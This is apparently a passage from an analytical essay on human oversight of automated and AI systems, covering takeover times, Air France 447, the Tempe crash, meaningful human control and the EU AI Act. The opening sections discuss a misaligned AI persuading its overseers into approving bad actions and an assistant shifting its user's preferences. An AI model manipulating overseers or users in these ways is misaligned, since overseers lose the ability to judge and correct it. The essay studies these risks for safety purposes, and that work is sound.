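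The same held for a small real decision, in which participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. This is reassuring about elections but much less so about oversight, because someone who approves an agent's plan may need to stay convinced for only a minute, and changing their mind months later won't undo actions such as sending an email.

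The researchers instructed these models to persuade paid volunteers about policies, not about an agent's next action, so the experiments don't show that AI systems mislead their overseers. Hackenburg and colleagues do raise the possibility that a misaligned AI could sway the people who audit it.

In the off-switch game, the formula 8 − 12ε treats human error as random, but a persuasive machine pushes errors towards approval. Suppose the human approves every good action and also a share q of the bad ones, because the machine argues well for everything it proposes. Deferring to the human is then worth 8 − 4q. If q reaches 1, the human approves every action and prevents no harm, so the value falls to 4, the same as when the machine acts alone.

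A further danger, Neth notes, is that an assistant's proposal might change what its user wants, and the assistant might have an incentive to make those wants easier to satisfy. For example, a travel assistant that persuaded its user to like a cheap room above a nightclub would score well by her new preferences. A basic assistance game can't represent this danger because it treats the human's goal as fixed from the start.

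Limiting the length of an AI's arguments is one possible defence, since slowing the AI reduced the debaters' disadvantage. But it would also withhold information, and a good adviser changes people's minds with relevant facts. It may be better for the person to record a provisional decision before reading the AI's case, and to check the main claims against another source before making the final decision. The team could then count how often the AI's argument turned a right answer into a wrong one.

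## Taking back control in time

Full control, management and co-control all assume that a person can step in when something goes wrong. A means of stopping a system is useful only if someone can use it soon enough:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm can't be undone

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when it detects a stopped lorry 120 metres ahead and alerts the driver. At that speed, it will reach the lorry in four seconds. A driver who takes over after three seconds is too late to stop before the lorry, because the car has already covered 90 metres and only 30 remain. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 30² / (2 × 7), or about 64 metres, to stop. It therefore hits the lorry at about 22 metres per second.

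The deadline for intervening is the last moment at which an action still works, which may be well before the harm occurs. The driver's deadline came only 1.9 seconds after the alert, when the car was 64 metres from the lorry.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all of them in simulators. The mean was 2.72 seconds, in which a car moving at 30 metres per second travels about 82 metres. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it reflects unhurried takeovers rather than the time drivers need.

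Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to takeover time, enough for the car to travel another 40 metres. In a few studies, drivers responded 1.41 seconds sooner to an audible alert than to one they could only see. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs* also lists silent failures, which give no alert, among the main influences on takeover time.

Drivers were one second faster the second time they had to take over. Most of the studies tested each person under several conditions, so the pooled mean probably understates how long a driver would take in a first real emergency.

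*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, found that a minority of drivers typically take much longer than the mean to retake control. In one experiment it cites, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. A driver one standard deviation slower would travel about 185 metres before taking over. Average times in records from four vehicle manufacturers were shorter, from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, but many of those drivers were presumably testers whose job was to watch the road.

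These studies usually measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake, which doesn't show that the driver has understood the situation. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, links faster takeovers to harsher acceleration, more weaving and moderately more crashes. Haste may cause some of those crashes, but the most dangerous situations also force people to respond quickly. Reviews have reached conflicting results on how those situations affect takeover time. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly in traffic, while the review of 51 studies reports the opposite on both points.

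Warning the driver much earlier only partly solves the problem. A ten-second warning at 30 metres per second requires the car to detect a problem 300 metres away. Liang and colleagues also cite evidence that drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. They suggest that cars predict how long each driver will need to take over and add a buffer.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why automation can make every part of an intervention slower. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and other process industries. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

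Operators who only watch a system find it hard to notice problems. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. The automation may also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

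Operators who take over suddenly also lack time to understand what is happening. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who responds to an alarm has to act on much less information.

Finally, operators lose practice. A skilled operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while an unpractised one makes it overshoot and swing around the target. Emergencies call for unusual actions, so they demand more skill than usual from operators who have had little chance to practise. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She also reported a concern that the operators of her day relied on skills from years of manual work, and that later generations would not have those skills.

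### Evidence on attention and skill

The vigilance research that Bainbridge cites began with Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a clock face for two hours and reported when it made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. This is a serious decline in performance, but it doesn't support Bainbridge's claim that watching for rare faults is "humanly impossible".

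People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. As an AI agent becomes more reliable, its reviewer may therefore miss a larger share of the faults that remain.

People also trust automation even when they could check it. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, pilots in classic simulator studies made errors about 55% of the time when the automation missed a problem or gave a wrong prompt, even though they had the information to catch the mistake. However, Vasta and Biondi's *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (2025) describes earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed.

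A 2025 study in Poland raised the possibility that AI can weaken experts' skills within months. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies done without AI at four centres that had introduced it to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

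The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the decline. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive when working without the AI, which would be just as bad for patients but easier to reverse.

In a randomised trial published in 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, researchers working with Anthropic, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on debugging, which people need to catch an AI system's mistakes. The trial covered a single short task, so it can't show whether the gap would last.

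Some skills seem to fade more than others. In a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a simulator with much of the automation switched off. Their hand-flying was mostly sound, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising instrument failures. That is worrying because a pilot has to work out what is wrong before good flying can help.

### Air France 447

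On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330, the same type of aircraft as Qantas Flight 72, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were in charge. According to the final report by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, ice crystals then probably blocked the aircraft's pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed.

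At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat said "I have the controls". Because the speed readings disagreed, the flight computers had also switched from normal law to alternate law and dropped their protection against stalling. The aircraft began to roll. The co-pilot corrected this with large movements of his stick and also pulled the nose up.

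Eleven seconds after the disconnection, his colleague said they had lost the speeds, and then that they were in alternate law. The aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute and slowing down. The colleague told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. He applied full thrust and pulled back on the stick again.

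During the next minute the aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. By then all three speed displays agreed again. At 2:11:37 the left-hand pilot took control, but the other pilot took it back almost at once without saying so. The captain returned about five seconds later, when the aircraft was at about 35,000 feet with its nose up, falling at 10,000 feet a minute.

At about that moment the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still deeply stalled. The warning depends on angle-of-attack readings, which the computers reject when the measured speed is below 60 knots. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again. At least twice he responded by pulling back, which silenced it.

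From 2:12 the captain tried to understand the situation, but he did not identify the stall either. Shortly before 2:14 both co-pilots were moving their sticks at the same time. The recordings end at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

The crew got little help from their instruments. Messages showed that the autopilot was off and that the control law had changed, but none showed that the speed readings disagreed. One message listed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. As on Flight 72, the pilots could not see the angle of attack. Guidance bars on their screens kept disappearing and returning, and at times indicated that they should raise the nose. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning.

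The BEA concluded that the crew never understood that the aircraft was stalling. The co-pilot may have thought it was going too fast. He may also have believed that an A330 could not stall, overlooking that stall protection exists only in normal law.

This crew would have scored well in a driving study, because they noticed the disconnection and took control within seconds. But they did not understand the problem, and they had very little time to work it out. The aircraft left its safe flight envelope less than a minute after the disconnection. The BEA judged that by about 2:12, even a determined crew that understood the problem might not have recovered.

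The co-pilots had never trained in hand-flying at high altitude, although the accident is often cited as a case of lost skill. They had practised losing their airspeed readings in a simulator a few months earlier, but with different symptoms. This fits Bainbridge's concern about later generations of operators better than her point about skills fading. The BEA found that other crews who lost their speed readings in cruise had not used the emergency manoeuvre either, and that nearly all those who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant.

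### Stopping a system and doing without it

On Flight 447 the automation switched itself off, so the crew did not need the power to stop it. They needed the ability to fly without it. A law can require a stop button, but the button is of little use to people who can't manage once they have pressed it. They have to meet a further condition:

time to restore the service another way < time people can go without it

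Suppose an AI agent runs a company's payroll. A manager can stop it in a second, but the staff expect to be paid on Friday, and nobody has calculated their pay by hand for years. If setting up a replacement would take three weeks, the manager will be tempted to leave a faulty agent running.

Recovering from a fault can take much longer than stopping it. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty software update after 78 minutes, but the update had already disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. Many needed repair by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

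### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the problem of dependence to whole societies. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes, even if elections continue as before.

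People can lose control of AI systems without any system rebelling. A company that keeps people in jobs that AI does more cheaply may lose business to one that doesn't, so each decision to delegate can be sensible by itself. The effects also spread from one area to another. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has more reason to listen to those companies and less to listen to voters.

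*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a scenario in which AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford basic necessities. Since no single machine causes this, the paper suggests that much of the response would have to involve managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

A gradual loss of control is hard to reverse in time because there is no clear signal of when it will be too late. People may not notice a problem while each step seems small, and by the time they do, they may have lost the skills and bargaining power they need to act.

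Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes the feedback that makes the loss worse but omits the feedback that would slow it. People who see their influence shrinking may organise, and the resulting conflict could halt the trend, reverse it or send countries in different directions. Jedlička still thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause severe social disruption before such AI arrives.

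He is right that an account of society that leaves out serious opposition is incomplete. But many forms of opposition depend on the influence that people would be losing. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. So the objection is strongest for the early stages, when people still have that influence.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish dependence from permanent disempowerment. People who delegate a great deal may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Their disempowerment is permanent only if they also lose every realistic way to regain control. For instance, a city depends completely on electricity, but its residents can still change how they regulate the supplier.

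The least certain part of the argument is the claim that people could never recover their influence. It is much easier to see how they could come to depend on AI. Warnings from people's own AI systems would help them notice the problem, but wouldn't let a worker stop rival firms from automating. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls for international coordination and more data collection. Although the argument is not a forecast, it gives governments a good reason to track how dependent they are becoming on AI.

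### Remedies with evidence behind them

Practice without automation helps, but the kind of practice matters. Drivers improved by one second on their second takeover, but it came soon after the first, so the result doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. Flight 447 shows that rehearsing a familiar scenario may not prepare people for a surprise. Annemarie Landman and colleagues reported in 2018 that pilots who had trained on varied, unpredictable problems handled an unexpected one better than pilots whose training was predictable, though the study tested only 20 pilots. The World Economic Forum article sensibly recommends that professionals who use AI regularly practice without it, but gives no measurements of how well this works.

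The evidence for early warnings is stronger. Zhang and colleagues found that a takeover request made drivers respond 0.58 seconds sooner on average. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, compared police-reported crashes. Cars with a forward collision warning had 27% fewer rear-end crashes than the same models without one. Cars that also braked automatically had 50% fewer, which suggests that a warning works best when the machine can act before the person responds. Warnings also have to be credible. The brief stall warnings at the start of Flight 447's emergency may have led the crew to distrust the continuous one that followed.

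Slowing a system down gives people more time. A car travelling at 15 metres per second needs about 61 metres to stop if the driver takes three seconds to take over and then brakes hard. At 30 metres per second, it needs about 154 metres. Liang and colleagues cite studies in which drivers with more time took over more steadily and had fewer accidents, though the benefit levelled off. An AI agent could similarly hold each email for ten minutes before sending it, or keep a copy of every file it deletes. A delay helps only if someone checks the agent's work during it, and a company can't use results from driving to decide how long the delay should be.

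A safe fallback state reduces how much a person has to understand in a hurry. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, but the procedure for unreliable airspeed serves a similar purpose by telling pilots what pitch and thrust to set. On Flight 447 the blocked probes gave false speeds for only about a minute, so holding roughly level flight would probably have given the crew time to work out what was wrong. As a fallback for the payroll agent, a clerk could pay everyone the same as last month on Friday, without knowing what had gone wrong, and correct the differences later.

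## Who is responsible when control is partial

When someone takes over too late, or never has a real chance to take over, others may still blame them for what the system did. Whether the blame is fair depends on what that person could have known and done.

We usually blame people only for harm they could have foreseen and prevented. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines would create a "responsibility gap" by causing harm that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. Suppose a clinic's AI agent, after learning from months of work, cancels an urgent appointment. Its makers could not have predicted this, because its behaviour depends on what it learned after release. The clinic's staff could not have stopped it, because it acted within a second. The agent itself cannot deserve blame.

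The gap in responsibility concerns blame more than compensation. A law can make a manufacturer pay for damage without proof of fault, and new EU product liability rules will do this for software sold from December 2026. Criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention or serious carelessness, so a victim's family might receive compensation even if no court finds anyone guilty.

The gap is also narrower than it first appears. The clinic could foresee that an agent with access to the diary would cancel some appointments wrongly, even if it could not foresee this particular cancellation, so it was careless to let the agent cancel urgent ones without a check. Matthias's argument is strongest when nobody could have foreseen even the general kind of harm.

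### Tracking and tracing

The best-known attempt to close the gap uses the idea of "meaningful human control", a phrase the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013 in the debate on autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave the idea a philosophical basis, starting from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will. In that theory, people control their actions in the sense that matters for blame if the process behind the action responds to reasons and is their own. A person with a severe phobia may be unable to respond to reasons, and a brainwashed person may be acting from a process that isn't their own.

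Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned these tests into two conditions for machines. One, "tracking", requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that the system would act differently if either were different. They give the example of a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

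Under "tracing", at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that this leaves a responsibility gap, even though everyone means well, because no one person meets both requirements.

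Neither condition requires anyone to control the system from moment to moment. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of a crash, but is responsible because of an earlier decision to drink. Similarly, a person can be responsible for a machine's action because of how they designed it, tested it or chose where to use it. Engineers can also improve tracking without changing the machine. A driverless car that can't deal safely with cyclists could still meet the tracking condition on a road that cyclists can't enter.

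Meaningful human control doesn't make a system good. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't spare civilians, the weapon may track the commander's reasons perfectly, but the attack is still a crime and the commander is clearly to blame.

### A managed agent and a shared steering wheel

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a managed system that partly fails the tracking test. The head of a research group has an AI agent that answers her email and arranges her meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. Each refusal to meet seems reasonable, because the time is taken or the topic is minor. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals go to students who need supervision.

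The agent tracks her immediate reasons, such as a diary clash. It doesn't track her commitment to teaching, because it would have declined the same meetings even if she hadn't cared about students. She can correct this through the anticipatory oversight that Baum and Laux describe, without approving each reply. Baum and colleagues add that her instructions should state which values the agent must weigh and when it must ask her, and that she should check its record for patterns. The tracing condition is met if she understands that the agent can go wrong in this way and that students will rightly expect her to answer for it.

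Baum and colleagues distinguish answering for harm from deserving blame for it. They argue that a professor whose agent neglects a student must explain herself to the student even if she was not at fault, because she could have taken precautions earlier. This duty to give reasons fills the gap in responsibility. It seems fair for someone who chose to use the agent, but less fair for an assistant whom the professor told to look after it.

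*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 24 drivers in a simulator of a co-controlled car. In one version, the car used haptic shared control while overtaking slower traffic. The motor followed a recorded path, which led towards a motorcyclist without warning in every automated run.

The automation failed the tracking test, since it would have followed the same path whatever the driver wanted. The car as a whole could still pass, but only if the driver was alert enough to see the motorcyclist and steer against the motor. The drivers also had a good basis for tracing, because George and colleagues had told them that the system might misdetect objects and that they had to intervene. The pilots of the first 737 MAX to crash had no such warning about MCAS.

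### Matching responsibility to ability

Tracking and tracing are too abstract for engineers to build from, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties that a system should have.

The first property is a defined "moral operational design domain", meaning the situations in which the system both can and ought to operate. Carmakers already specify the roads and weather that an automated car can handle. An employer would also have to ask whether software that can score applicants' facial expressions ought to be used that way. The second property is compatible representations, which the captain of Flight 72 and his computers lacked. In hiring, for example, the software's measure of "teamwork" needs to roughly match what the employer and the applicants both mean by the word.

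The third property matters most for blame. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take it from work by Frank Flemisch and others, and it amounts to:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to decide, and should have authority only over what they are able to do. Suppose a manager may reject any candidate that hiring software recommends, but sees only a score and has 30 seconds for each application. The manager has full authority to reject candidates but little ability to assess them, so more authority would not help. The company could instead explain the scores and allow more time, or place more of the responsibility on whoever chose the software and set its pass mark.

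Nobody can apply this rule as a calculation, because responsibility and ability can't be measured in the same units. The rule could also reward ignorance, since an executive who never asks how the software works has less ability to control it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a way to block this excuse by arguing that users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make such checks possible.

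The fourth property is an explicit link between the system's actions and people who know they are responsible. People who make decisions about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for the effects, and investigators should later be able to trace a harmful action back to the decisions behind it.

### Disputed meanings and attempts at measurement

Governments have supported meaningful human control without agreeing on what it is. *Human-controllable AI* reports that the term has no universally accepted definition and that the United States considers it subjective and ambiguous. Some experts on autonomous weapons think a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others think it is enough for commanders to follow proper targeting procedures before they launch the weapon. A treaty that required "meaningful human control" without choosing between these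 views could be read both as banning a weapon and as permitting it. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) finds that interpretations have diverged as more fields have adopted the idea.

A deeper difficulty is that people's reasons can conflict. A passenger may want a driverless car to speed, while the public wants it to obey the limit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would have it follow the traffic rules, but their theory has no general rule for whose reasons count. People have to settle that by moral argument or by law.

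In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) finds current accounts of such control ambiguous. As Baum and colleagues explain his view, a system should track the considerations that really count for or against an action, not just those that motivate its user. But some of these considerations apply to everyone. A car that avoids pedestrians responds to a reason we all share, so we can't tell from its behaviour who is responsible for it. Baum and colleagues reply that reasons also attach to roles, such as a supervisor's duty to her students. This helps when the role is clear, but roles can conflict, as when a student needs help on the day a report to the funder is due. The objection is weaker against the original theory, which uses tracing as well as tracking to identify a responsible person.

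Since 2025, researchers have tried to make meaningful human control easier to test. Calvert proposes principles and a framework for use in any field. He also describes an earlier method that scores tracing in automated driving by rating how much meaningful control each person involved can exert. Such a score can show where control is weakest, but it depends on someone's judgement about each person.

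George and colleagues instead compared drivers' behaviour with their answers to questions based on three of the four properties. They tested the shared steering wheel against traded control, in which the motor gave way completely once the driver pushed hard enough. With shared steering, drivers reacted faster to the failures, used less force and kept a larger safety margin from the motorcyclist. Part of the difference in reaction time may be because the researchers detected reactions differently in the two versions.

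The more a driver and the motor pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Drivers felt more in control when they had reacted more slowly, the opposite of what George and colleagues had predicted. A feeling of control is therefore poor evidence of the ability to prevent a crash. The researchers treat their results as preliminary because the drivers were young people from one university and the study used a single question to measure a complicated idea such as responsibility.

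### The Tempe crash

People who are held responsible for more than they control can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France 447.

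On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was alone in the driver's seat, where her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its final report in 2019.

The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour and was roughly 110 metres away when it detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and lost track of her earlier movement each time it reclassified her. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crossing. When it recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, it waited one second before acting, a delay Uber had added to prevent unnecessary hard braking. It alerted Vasquez only 0.2 seconds before impact.

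Vasquez could do nothing useful after the alert, but she was also supposed to watch the road herself. The NTSB found that she had been looking down at her phone for much of the trip, and investigators found that it was streaming a television programme. The NTSB also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

Uber's managers had made Vasquez's job harder. Several months before the crash, they had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, leaving one person to stay alert through long stretches when little happened. They had cameras that showed whether operators were watching the road but seldom reviewed the footage. They had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision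 of its operators as contributing factors.

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez bears some of the blame, because she could have watched the road and didn't. But the criminal case reached only her, the person with the least influence over the system's design. She had no say in the one-second delay or the loss of the second operator. As with the programmers and the commander, Uber's engineers were in a position to know the software's limits, while the operator had the duty to make up for them. Blaming Vasquez for her distraction doesn't rule out holding Uber's managers responsible for relying on one person's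 attention.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and border control. It would not have applied directly to the Uber car even in Europe, because vehicles have their own approval rules. An ordinary email agent would usually fall outside it too.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system, rather than on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The table lists each part of Article 14 and the kind of control it seems to assume.

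| Part | What it requires | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | Providers design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use | Human influence during use, under any arrangement |
| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse | Management, because it judges oversight by its results |
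| 14(3) | Measures match the system's risk, autonomy and context; providers build them in or specify them for deployers | Full control where built-in limits fix what the system can do; management where deployers supervise it |
| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies | Management |
| 14(4)(b) | Overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output | Co-control, because the output shapes the person's own decision |
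| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Co-control |
| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output | Co-control in which the human prevails; management when they reverse a result afterwards |
| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Human authority over whether the system runs, and time to use it |
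| 14(5) | Nobody acts on a remote biometric identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it | Full control over that one step |

In the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, 14(4) requires only that the overseer be "enabled" to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could meet this duty by supplying good instructions and an override, even if the overseer never used them. Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Together the two articles come close to matching responsibility with authority and ability, but they don't specify whom a court should blame after an accident.

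Clause 14(4)(b) calls for awareness of automation bias, but this awareness may do little to prevent it. The rule in 14(5) that two people must separately confirm an identification is more demanding. The commentary *EU AI Act Human Oversight* stresses the word "separately" because a second person who only countersigns has not confirmed anything. The law allows exceptions to this rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a mistaken identification can do serious harm.

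Some of the clauses are hard to apply to AI agents, because a harmful pattern may become visible only after hundreds of acceptable actions. Baum and colleagues argue that the duty in Article 14(4)(a) to detect "unexpected performance" should cover such patterns. They also think no one should deploy a high-risk agent until people can oversee it properly, but they leave open whether the Act requires this.

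These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as toys and lifts.

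One reason for the delay was that European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply, including one on logging, transparency and human oversight. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues record that experts were still asking when oversight counts as effective enough and how standards could make the duties clearer. One proposal from the seminar is that overseers need enough power over the system, enough information about the situation and the right intentions. Its proponents argue that overseers with the right intentions are effective exactly when they are also morally responsible. If so, an overseer who lacks the power or information to prevent harm should not take the blame for it.

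### Whether oversight rules protect flawed systems

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks rules like Article 14 can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that most people can't provide the oversight these policies require. An agency can then defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. The policy makes the algorithm seem safe and shifts blame from the agency and its supplier to that official, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

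Several experiments support his first claim. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Green and Yiling Chen in which online volunteers, rather than judges, received case files on criminal defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. Volunteers who saw the score predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone. They also judged the accuracy of the algorithm and of their own predictions poorly, and the score raised their estimates of risk more for Black defendants than for white ones.

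Professionals can also fail to correct errors. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 45% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced chose correctly only 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

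At those rates, the most experienced group would be right only about 78% of the time (0.9 × 82 + 0.1 × 45) when using an AI system that was itself right 90% of the time. They would correct nearly half of the system's errors but also overrule many of its right answers. The calculation is only illustrative, because radiologists might behave differently with a system that made fewer errors.

Field evidence is more favourable to oversight. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova published a 2020 study of child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decided which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A faulty computer system showed them some wrong risk scores. The staff were more likely to go against the system's recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had other information about each family, and the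 law left the decision to them.

But people may ignore a useful system as well as obey a faulty one, so departing from a recommendation isn't always a correction. Megan Stevenson found in 2018 that judges in Kentucky changed their decisions after the state required them to consider a risk tool, then gradually returned to their old habits. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, so they may not show how people behave in a job they know well.

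Green's evidence is a good reason not to treat an overseer as proof that a system is safe. It is a weaker reason to abolish oversight, because without an overseer nobody could correct any of a flawed algorithm's errors. Someone refused a benefit also needs a person with the power to reconsider the case. Article 14 requires oversight in addition to other safeguards, such as the Act's separate rules on accuracy and data quality.

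Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve it. The burden of proof would then fall on the people who choose the system. This proposal is compatible with Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively". Langer and colleagues suggest measuring how often overseers detect and override wrong outputs. An employer whose staff caught one error in five in such a test could not fairly blame the employee who approved the next mistake.

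## Choosing and combining the three in an oversight design

An employer whose staff catch only one error in five has to find a better arrangement or stop using the machine for the task. The choice depends largely on whether people can prevent a failure or only deal with it afterwards. Manheim and Homewood base their framework for supervising AI systems on this distinction.

### Preventing failures and finding them

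In this framework, control means technical and operational measures that people apply before or while a system runs to prevent failures, such as an infusion pump's mechanism that blocks an overdose. Oversight covers policy and governance, along with what people do to detect failures, repair the damage and discourage future failures. Examples include an inquiry into an overdose or a law that makes the manufacturer pay for it.

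People can also oversee a system while it runs, but this prevents harm only if they also have some control over it. An alarm for a pump running too fast is useless to a nurse who can't stop the pump.

Full control through fixed limits is entirely control in this sense. Management uses both control and oversight. Co-control counts as control if the person exercises real judgement. Manheim and Homewood warn that some systems include a person only as a formality, which gives an automated process "a veneer of human oversight".

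Fixed limits require people to understand the system as well as engineers understand a fuel injector. Real-time control by a person requires attention, training and a display the person can interpret. Oversight depends above all on detecting failures, which reviewers miss because they are inattentive or lack the relevant knowledge. A second pharmacist may notice a wrong dose that a tired colleague overlooked, but adding a third won't help catch a drug interaction that none of them knows about.

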